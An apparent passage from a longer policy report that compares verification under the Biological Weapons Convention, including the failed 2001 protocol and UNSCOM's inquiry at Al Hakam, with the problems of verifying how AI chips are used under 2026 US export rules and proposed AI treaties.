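The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and now has 189 members. Members may not make or keep any microbe or toxin of a type, or in a quantity, that lacks a peaceful justification such as developing a vaccine. They also may not have weapons or equipment designed to use microbes or toxins for hostile purposes. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than on a list of forbidden microbes, it covers microbes that nobody could have engineered in 1972, and hospitals and vaccine makers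 can still work with dangerous ones.

The disadvantage is that an inspector often cannot see a purpose. A fermenter, a tank that keeps microbes warm and fed while they multiply, can grow yeast for animal feed, bacteria that kill crop pests, or anthrax. Even growing anthrax may be lawful if the amount is small and it is for testing a vaccine. Iraq's weapons scientists noticed this overlap. According to the United Nations (2005), someone had proposed by the end of 1986 that an existing protein plant at Al Taji, near Baghdad, be attached to the weapons programme.

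Counting the microbes doesn't solve the problem, because they reproduce. A bacterium that divides every half hour can have about 17 million descendants after 12 hours. A government could keep a tiny, lawful stock and grow a large one when it wanted to, so biology has no equivalent of the 25 kg of uranium-235 that nuclear inspectors look for.

The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, which helped draft the treaty, expanded its secret weapons programme around the time it signed. The programme employed up to 65,000 people at several hundred facilities, under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

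### From VEREX to the draft protocol

In 1991 the convention's members set up VEREX, a group of government experts, to study whether verification was technically possible. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures. Some measures could be carried out remotely, such as satellite imaging and reviews of trade data and scientific publications. Others required access to a site, such as interviews, audits, sampling and permanently installed instruments. The experts asked whether each measure could distinguish prohibited from permitted work, and how it would affect commercial secrets. They concluded that some measures would strengthen the convention and could increase confidence in compliance "to varying degrees", but they did not conclude that inspectors could reliably detect a weapons programme.

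A body called the Ad Hoc Group started negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995. By 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of more than 200 pages, with four main elements:

- **Declarations.** Members would have to report their most relevant sites, including biodefence facilities, high-containment laboratories and certain production plants.
- **Random visits.** Up to four inspectors would spend at most two days at a declared site. No country would receive more than seven of these visits a year.
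- **Clarification.** If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, other members could ask questions and, if necessary, request a visit.
- **Investigations.** Inspectors could examine a suspicious facility, or an area where someone might have used a biological weapon.

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, defended the text. They assumed that members would declare about 2,500 sites worldwide and that inspectors would visit 3.6% of them a year. At that rate, a declared site would have about a 31% chance of at least one random visit in ten years:

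1 − 0.964^10 ≈ 0.31

A government that wanted to avoid even this risk could do its forbidden work at an undeclared site. The protocol could expose that work only if another member became suspicious and asked for clarification or an investigation.

### The American objections

More than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported using Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support it, even with changes. The talks then collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

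The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argues first that the protocol would detect very little cheating. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and their number and locations kept changing. Members would therefore declare only some of their relevant sites, inspectors would visit only some of those, and most visits would be in countries unlikely to cheat. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

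Mahley also wanted to protect biodefence, the work of preparing for a biological attack. The United States had the largest biodefence programme any participant had described. Requiring members to declare all such work would reveal sensitive military information, but if they could leave some of it out, a cheat could use the same exemptions.

The remaining objection was that visits could expose trade secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market, and its equipment layout can reveal what makes production efficient. Companies could restrict what visitors saw, but then a competitor or hostile government might accuse them of hiding something.

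### What the practice visits showed

Pearson and colleagues replied that the negotiators had never tried to list every site that could conceivably make a weapon. National surveys had found 30 to 50 sites to declare in Canada, 40 in Italy, and 50 in the five Nordic countries combined. They also thought Mahley should have compared the protocol with the alternative, in which governments would have only voluntary reports of uneven quality, press stories and their own intelligence.

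The protocol's defenders had better evidence on trade secrets. Between 1996 and 2000, governments submitted papers on 11 practice visits. Iran's was to a vaccine and serum plant, Switzerland's was to an industrial production plant, and Spain's and Australia's included biodefence facilities. Observers from other countries attended several of the visits. Pearson and colleagues conclude that the visits posed minimal risk to commercial or military secrets. They add that the US Food and Drug Administration already carried out about 22,000 inspections a year, compared with the protocol's maximum of seven random visits. In September 2000, Mahley had also told Congress that chemical weapons inspections had not compromised sensitive information and that he was confident officials could protect biological sites equally well.

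The practice visits are much weaker evidence about detection. The hosts had volunteered, and Pearson and colleagues do not report that any of them hid a mock weapons project to see whether the visitors would find it. They answer this objection mainly by arguing that the protocol was meant to build confidence and make cheats fear exposure, and that the group's mandate did not mention uncovering illegal work. That is a reasonable defence of the protocol, but it concedes a good deal to Mahley, because a government would still not have known whether a rival had a weapons programme.

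James Leonard, a former American ambassador, took a position between the two. He thought the protocol was clearly imperfect but that completing it would make the United States more secure, according to a summary published with *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), Mahley's testimony to Congress earlier that month.

The protocol might have failed even with American support. Mahley quoted one delegation that wanted to delete the protections for company secrets. He also quoted a demand that members dissolve their separate export controls once the protocol took effect. The United States and its allies would probably have refused both.

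About six weeks after the rejection, The New York Times revealed three secret American biodefence projects. One aimed to build a working cluster bomb for biological agents to study the threat. The government said the projects were defensive and therefore legal. Several legal scholars disagreed, partly because the convention's ban on such weapons has no exception for defensive research and partly because the government had left the projects out of its voluntary reports. An inspector who found such a bomb would have needed to know why its owners had built it, and even then lawyers would have disputed whether it was legal.

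### Al Hakam's chicken feed

After the Gulf War of 1991, a UN commission called UNSCOM had to find and eliminate Iraq's biological weapons. One site it examined was Al Hakam, a large complex southwest of Baghdad. Iraq had built the plant to produce biological weapons and had made thousands of litres of anthrax there before the war, but said that it grew microbes to add protein to chicken feed and made a bacterial insecticide.

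The cover story was partly true. The Middle East Policy Council notes that the products Iraq showed the inspectors were professionally made. Several sources later told the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that the insecticide work was a cover for keeping the plant's equipment and capability. Inspectors watching the fermenters in the early 1990s could therefore have seen the civilian production Iraq had declared.

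The buildings looked suspicious. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Al Hakam / Al Hakum*, which draws on UN reports, describes expensive air filters on an animal house, a layout more like that of a military site, and a false certificate stating that a fermenter was going elsewhere. But Iraq said the filters prevented the spread of animal diseases. When inspectors asked for another building's ventilation plans, Iraq said it had lost that page.

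Iraq found it harder to explain its imports of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which microbes multiply. It said the medium was for hospitals. Hospitals use very small amounts in diagnostic tests, and medium spoils quickly once opened, so suppliers normally sell it in packages of 0.1 to 1 kg. In 1988 Iraq had imported it in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The types of medium were also not the ones hospitals used most, according to a 1995 UN report that FAS quotes.

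The inspectors could then ask where all of it had gone:

medium unaccounted for = imports − hospital use − remaining stock − proven losses

The inspectors accounted for inputs, so they did not have to recognise a weapons fermenter. Although Iraq could justify the tanks by showing them some chicken feed, it still needed a believable use for every drum of material.

Such a calculation is weakest on losses. Iraq declared some of the medium "lost", but a former member of its weapons programme told the Iraq Survey Group that about 550 kg of this had gone into undeclared anthrax. Although this is one person's account, it shows why inspectors need evidence of losses as well as of use.

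Accounting for growth medium showed that Iraq's declaration was false, but inspectors needed documents and witnesses to learn what Iraq had made. They took four years to establish what the Al Hakam site was, and Iraq admitted to an offensive programme only in 1995. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the discovery of most of the hidden programme to the chance defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law.

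UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996. It spared three industrial chillers because Iraq had asked to use them in hospitals. Iraq then moved one to an industrial plant's production line without giving the required 30 days' notice, and the inspectors had to install a camera there.

### Why chemical inspections went further

The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans purposes, but its inspectors regularly visit commercial plants. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how closely they relate to weapons and how widely industry uses them. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1. Pearson and colleagues give the inspection plans for 2000, early in the treaty's life:

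| What the site makes | Sites open to inspection | Inspections planned for 2000 | Inspections as a share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | 35 | 25 | About 70% |
| Schedule 2 chemicals | 178 | 67 | 38% |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 429 | 34 | 8% |
| Other organic chemicals | About 5,500 | 6 | 0.1% |

The treaty thus concentrates inspections on a few hundred sites that make listed chemicals, and gives much less attention to the thousands of plants that might be able to make them. It also exempts small amounts. For example, a site that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year does not have to declare them.

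Mahley argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification model would not work for biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so they are made in a limited number of recognisable plants, and finding an undeclared one is suspicious in itself, whereas almost any biological facility of a reasonable size could make a weapon. Pearson and colleagues objected that a state can also make chemical weapons from less hazardous ingredients, and that both treaties cover toxins. The protocol's planned rate of random visits, 3.6%, was also between the chemical treaty's inspection rates for Schedule 3 chemicals and for other organic chemicals.

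The objection weakens Mahley's contrast but doesn't remove it. A militarily useful stock of most chemical weapons weighs tonnes, and making it takes tonnes of purchased ingredients. Inspectors can compare these amounts with the plant's records. A biological programme can start from a few cells, so its inputs show up in the records only when it begins large-scale production, as Iraq's did.

### Too little access or too much

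Coe and Vaynman use the trade-off between transparency and security to explain why governments so rarely agree to limit weapons. In the model, one state could arm secretly while another monitors it. Leaving out the model's discount on future benefits, cheating does not pay if:

chance of being caught × benefits lost ≥ chance of success × gain from the weapon − cost of trying

Suppose an attempt costs 1 unit, has a 10% chance of success in a given period, and would gain the cheat 60 units, while being caught would lose the cheat benefits worth 10. The expected net gain before any penalty is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5, so the chance of being caught must be at least 50% to deter the attempt. In the model, a successful attempt always becomes known, which provides 10 percentage points of that. Inspectors must therefore detect at least 44% of unsuccessful attempts, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.5.

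The monitoring state needs a minimum level of access. The other state can allow access only up to a maximum, above which inspectors would learn so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, the two states cannot make a deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

In Iraq, for example, the office responsible for hiding weapons programmes was also in charge of Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which senior American officials took as a sign of guilt.

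The trade-off is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick, possible at many sites and similar to civilian work, and when those sites contain other secrets. Biology has all these features, and Vaynman and Volpe count it among the technologies hardest to control. Coe and Vaynman's theory fits the American concern about biodefence well, but it fits the concern about trade secrets less well because a company's loss to a competitor does not change the military balance.

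The theory also conflicts with Mahley's strongest claim, that in biology even the greatest possible access would not be enough. Coe and Vaynman assume that enough access would always reveal cheating, and that the difficulty is getting a government to accept it. Nobody has tested either view by giving inspectors unlimited access to a country with a large, working biotechnology industry.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile facilities anywhere, at any time. American officials later realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. The intermediate-range missile treaty that the two countries signed in 1987 used more limited inspections. At one production facility, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type, without revealing the design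 of the permitted ones.

### The convention in 2026

The convention's members have exchanged annual reports on their biological activities since the 1980s, but only slightly more than half take part. In December 2022, members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, including verification. After its August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left to complete its recommendations for a review conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a system for reviewing new science but still disagreed about restrictions on transferring biological materials and technology, which had also divided the Ad Hoc Group in 2001. On 7 December, UN secretary-general António Guterres told the group's meeting in Geneva that AI could greatly increase the threat of biological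 weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026).

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. Software could compare trade records, scientific papers and declarations much faster than UNSCOM's staff could, and might flag another shipment of oversized drums. But governments would have to supply accurate records, let inspectors follow up on the results, and trust a system that a rival might have built. Faster analysis would not give inspectors access or protect secrets, the issues over which the 2001 talks failed.

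### Are AI chips more like chemicals or microbes?

Large-scale AI has some of the features that made chemical inspections possible. Nearly all leading-edge chips come from one manufacturer, and chips, unlike pathogens, do not reproduce. The 29,000 chips in the earlier training example would draw tens of megawatts. The number of buildings that can supply that much power is far smaller than the thousands of American sites Mahley considered relevant to biological weapons.

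AI inspectors could also have better evidence about the past. A data-centre operator that has handed over commitments to its records cannot rewrite those records afterwards, whereas a biologist can clean a fermenter before a visit. Under compute accounting, inspectors would ask the operator to explain all its chip time, much as UNSCOM asked Iraq to explain all its growth medium. This would be harder with chips, because a cloud company can name a plausible use for almost any amount of chip time. Iraq's drums of growth medium were suspicious because hospitals could not have needed them.

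Protecting secrets looks harder for chips than for biotechnology. Mahley worried that visitors would infer trade secrets from the size and layout of a plant. In a data centre, a visitor with enough access could copy the product itself. The isolated computers described earlier are meant to do what the missile sensor did, but the sensor could rely on physical differences between missiles.

AI also changes faster than diplomats usually work. Operators can switch chips overnight between serving users and training models, so a two-day visit would reveal little about the rest of the year. A treaty's definitions could go out of date too. The Ad Hoc Group negotiated for six and a half years. About that long before December 2026, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs but could not do a programmer's work.

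How closely the two cases match depends on what an AI agreement forbids. A limit on very large training runs would resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention, because inspectors could concentrate on a few big sites and ignore small quantities of chips. A ban on certain uses of finished models would be much more like the Biological Weapons Convention, because compliance would depend on the user's purpose and a few chips might be enough to violate the ban.

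## How far do today's licences and proposed agreements rely on declared use?

The United States makes some exports of AI chips conditional on what buyers say they will do with them. In 2026 it issued one rule for chips sold to China and another for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Both rules depend mainly on what companies report about their customers, and very little on evidence of what the chips compute.

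### What H200 buyers have to promise

BIS, the American export control agency, used to refuse almost every application to ship advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 it began considering applications individually for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. The exporter makes the certifications but has to get much of the information from the buyer. The main ones are:

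- The chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.
- No military user or other barred party will have remote access. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended cloud customers from China, Russia and six other places.
- If the buyer is a cloud company, neither it nor its customers will pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. They also will not let barred parties use the resulting models.
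- The buyer has physical security at the site, which the exporter must describe.
- Exports to China will not delay American orders, or exceed half the computing power that American customers have received from the same product.

A Chinese internet company can train a frontier model on licensed H200s without breaking any of these promises, but it would break one if it let a military institute use the model. The training might be identical in both cases, so even a perfect record of the computation would not reveal the violation.

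The promise about trained models is also hard to check, because weights contain no record of the chips used to train them. A developer with both licensed H200s and Chinese chips could train a model on the H200s and claim to have used the Chinese ones. Read literally, the condition would stop cloud customers from publishing weights they had trained on H200s, although many Chinese developers routinely publish their weights.

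Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the sale. It checks that the chips' speed, memory and connections do not exceed the figures in the licence application. This could catch an exporter shipping a better chip than BIS had approved, but it gives no information about how the buyer plans to use the chips.

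The rule's only provision for checks after delivery is that BIS "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, by any method it considers appropriate. The rule does not mention visits, logs or remote monitoring, which the safeguard plans of the 1990s could include, at least on paper. BIS can check an exporter's American sales figures itself, but it would need China's cooperation or good intelligence to check who is using a data centre in Shenzhen.

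The think tank CNAS (2026) called the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". That fairly describes what BIS could detect, but the licences still give the agency some leverage. A large Chinese company that wants more H200s next year has a reason not to get caught cheating, and BIS can refuse its next application without proving a violation in court.

### How many chips have gone to China?

Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that Nvidia had sent its first H200s to China by late August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer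 shipping them but did not explain why.

In *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), the law firm Fenwick read the January rule as still presuming refusal for any company headquartered in China. Yet Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which shows how much discretion officials have.

Beijing has held up imports too, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. CNAS estimated that the rule's cap would allow almost 900,000 chips of this kind into China, enough to run the earlier 29,000-chip example about 30 times at once. China's own restrictions have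 so far kept most of that computing power out of use.

### A threshold of about 750 chips

The November rule covers chips that Chinese companies use without owning them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules did not cover renting out computing power over a network. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026), BIS reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China need a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. A company could avoid that requirement by renting someone else's chips.

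Suppliers now need a licence for data centres that provide Chinese companies with "significant" computing power, defined as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its theoretical speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 chips:

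12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750

The Indonesian deal described earlier, with 2,304 chips of a newer and faster type, would be more than three times the threshold. A site just below the threshold could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That is more than MIRI's draft treaty would allow for a training run, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take such a site more than ten years.

A developer might respond by renting 700 chips at each of several sites. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work and data as a unified whole. This definition should cover ordinary training across several sites, because the sites must communicate constantly. It is less clear whether it covers unconnected sites that each generate synthetic data and send it to the same customer.

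### Who has to know about the customer?

A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge", at the time of the sale, that the chips are for a data centre serving Chinese companies above the threshold. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control. If a data centre takes on large Chinese customers after it receives the chips, its owner or operator may have to get the licence.

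In the Malaysian case, a data centre that checked only the customer's registration would have found no link to China. Under the new rule, it would have to ask who owned the offshore parent, and perhaps why the customer needed 300 servers.

BIS says that one aim is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models. But the threshold does not depend on the workload, so it covers a data centre that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese airline for weather forecasting but not one that rents 700 to a Chinese AI developer for training.

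The exception is for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses products for shoppers or posts for social media users. These do not need a licence because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. This part of the rule depends on the workload, so someone has to establish what the chips are running. The rule's official summary describes checks on customers but no technical check on their computations.

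Sensors would struggle to tell permitted work from forbidden work. Developers train recommender systems on accelerators too, so a classifier that recognises training would flag both. ByteDance, for instance, both recommends videos and develops language models. A verifier could ask ByteDance to rerun samples of its recommender jobs in a trusted facility, but the company would have to agree, and the verifier would also need to account for the rest of the chips' time.

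The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January and could still revise the rule.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

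### What a cloud provider can see

Both rules rely on cloud companies to find out who is using the chips. A cloud company knows the name on the account and who pays the bill. It also knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, how much data goes in and out, and often the chips' power and memory readings. Suppose that a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. The bill alone shows that the customer can have performed at most about 10^24 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier:

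1,000 × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10^24 FLOP

If the power readings rise and fall in a regular cycle, the provider could reasonably suspect training, but could not tell from the readings whether the model was meant to help shoppers or choose military targets.

How much more the provider can see depends on the service. If it runs a model for its customers, it can read their requests and screen them for banned uses. If it rents out bare machines, customers install their own software, and its contracts may forbid it to inspect the machines. Confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip processes it, can prevent the provider from seeing the work, whether the customer is a hospital handling patient records or a weapons programme.

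A customer can also divide its work among providers. If it rents 100 chips from each of ten companies, each company sees only a tenth of the total. A regulator that received reports from all ten could add them up if the customer used the same identity each time. Resellers make this harder, because the data centre's operator may know only the reseller's name.

Providers have mixed incentives because reporting a customer means losing its business. Exporters had the same problem when the Commerce Department left them to monitor supercomputer safeguard plans. The November rule is meant to counter this by allowing restrictions on future chips for data centres that don't comply, which would probably hurt a growing provider more than losing one customer. This threat is less persuasive under the January rule, because the cloud company is in China and has to look for military customers on behalf of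 a foreign government while answering to its own.

### International proposals

The draft agreements that would cap or pause training include more verification than either export rule, because they would bind governments that do not trust each other. Under MIRI's draft treaty, access to code and data would give inspectors nearly direct evidence of declared training runs. Inspectors would still have to account for how the chips were used the rest of the time to rule out undeclared runs.

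AI 2040's Plan A would temporarily pause all new training. This simplifies verification in one respect, because verifiers would only have to check whether declared chips were doing anything other than inference, not measure the size of a training run. But a complete pause leaves much less room for error than a high cap, since even a few minutes of fine-tuning would break it and verifiers would have to detect that. Negotiators would probably need to exempt small runs, and verifiers would then have to measure run size after all.

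Governments' own initiatives in 2026 have been much less specific:

- France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings to one another about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither commitment verifies use, because a test shows what a model can do and not whether a data centre is running it. The United States and China did not sign.
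- António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries on 23 November to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This is an appeal to start negotiating, so it does not yet include any method of verification.
- Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, lists independent checks among its subjects. Those checks could in principle include workloads, but no method for this has been announced.

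The most detailed plans for verifying use come from researchers who have no power to adopt them, while governments have not yet settled in their own initiatives how to verify it.

### What evidence does each rule need?

| Rule | Evidence needed | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The chips stay in a given country | Timed replies from the chips, or inspectors reading serial numbers | Inspections exist now. Developers have demonstrated timed replies on H100s, but not on millions of chips whose owners want to cheat |
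| No large rentals to certain companies | Ownership records, contracts, and the number of chips each customer uses | Exists now, mostly in the hands of cloud companies |
| No military user | Customer records, plus documents, interviews or intelligence to test them | Exists now but is often incomplete. No sensor provides it |
| No training above a threshold | A count of the chips, repetition of declared work, and proof that no large undeclared job ran | Counting exists now. Power classifiers and re-execution are in prototype. A complete account of a site's computing is only proposed |
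| Only approved models run | Commitments to the approved weights, and checks that sampled outputs came from them | Prototypes work on individual models. A system that covers everything a data centre runs is only proposed |

The two American rules use the kinds of evidence in the second and third rows. Governments can collect this evidence today, so it was a sensible choice for rules that had to work in 2026. But an agreement that limits training would need evidence about training, which even good customer records do not provide.

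A high enough limit on training can also be easier to verify than the fourth row suggests. A site with 750 H100s, for example, could not complete a run of 10^26 FLOP this year, whatever its workload. Inspectors could check such sites by counting chips and use the experimental methods only at the few sites large enough to break the rule, as long as no one combines small sites for a single run.

### When a finding is ambiguous

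Under the American rules, BIS grants the licences, investigates suspected violations and can impose penalties. The rules also let the Commerce Department penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States. A government can run such a system for its own exports, but rivals in an agreement would not accept each other as investigator and judge. Referring disputes to the UN Security Council, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, would not help much with the United States or China, because both have a veto.

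An agreement could instead assign investigations to a joint body with members from third countries. The agreement would have to define in advance what counts as a problem and what the operator must do about it, because any rule written after an alarm would look designed to help or hurt the operator.

Numbers can do some of the work of telling an error from a violation. Suppose that a verifier repeats 3,200 records a day, and that faulty hardware makes one honest record in 10,000 come out wrong. Over 30 days, the verifier should expect about 10 mismatches from an honest operator:

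30 × 3,200 × 0.0001 = 9.6

An operator who also falsified 0.1% of its records would produce about 106 mismatches in a month. A single mismatch would therefore not justify an accusation, since an honest operator would have one roughly every three days, but 100 in a month would. The error rate here is invented, and a real agreement would need to measure it on equipment that both sides had tested together. An operator would have an incentive to make its hardware look unreliable during those tests.

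The investigators can also test the operator's explanation. If the operator blames a faulty chip, the mismatches should all come from that chip, and the chip should make more errors when the investigators run it. If the operator blames an unrecorded software update, repeating the work with the newer version should give the recorded result. Explanations they cannot test, such as a lost file, deserve much less credit, and Iraq gave UN inspectors several of this kind. An agreement could therefore treat missing records as a failure in themselves, with some allowance for ordinary disk faults.

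Classifier alarms are harder to resolve than mismatches, because an alarm indicates only that the work looks like training and does not identify a particular false statement. Investigators could ask for the chip's records from the hour of the alarm and repeat the work. If the operator had kept no records, they would have only the classifier's known error rate and the operator's own account.

Suspicions about purpose are harder still to resolve. If a data centre rents chips to a materials company whose main customer turns out to be a missile maker, the data centre may have lied, failed to ask, or asked and been deceived. The computation would be the same in all three cases, but under the American "knowledge" standard the penalty depends on which one it was. Investigators would therefore need emails, contracts and testimony from the people who arranged the deal.

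### People as evidence

Evidence of purpose has often come from people, as it did in Iraq and with the Russian nuclear ministry's computers. AI companies have many employees who know what a large training run is for. Wasil, Reed and colleagues list whistleblowers as one way to detect violations of an AI agreement. A treaty could protect people who report to inspectors, and it could allow inspectors to interview engineers in private.

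These sources have weaknesses. An informant may be mistaken or hold a grudge, and an engineer whose family lives under the government in question may not speak freely in any interview. Intelligence agencies often cannot show their evidence without exposing how they got it, so other governments may not believe them. Inspectors can also lose access if they are suspected of working for a foreign agency, a suspicion that was partly justified in Iraq.

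A tip is most useful when inspectors can check it against records that the operator has already committed to. In the earlier example of one falsified training step in 100,000, 300 random checks had a 0.3% chance of finding it. If an engineer's tip narrows the search to 1,000 steps, the same 300 checks have a 30% chance.
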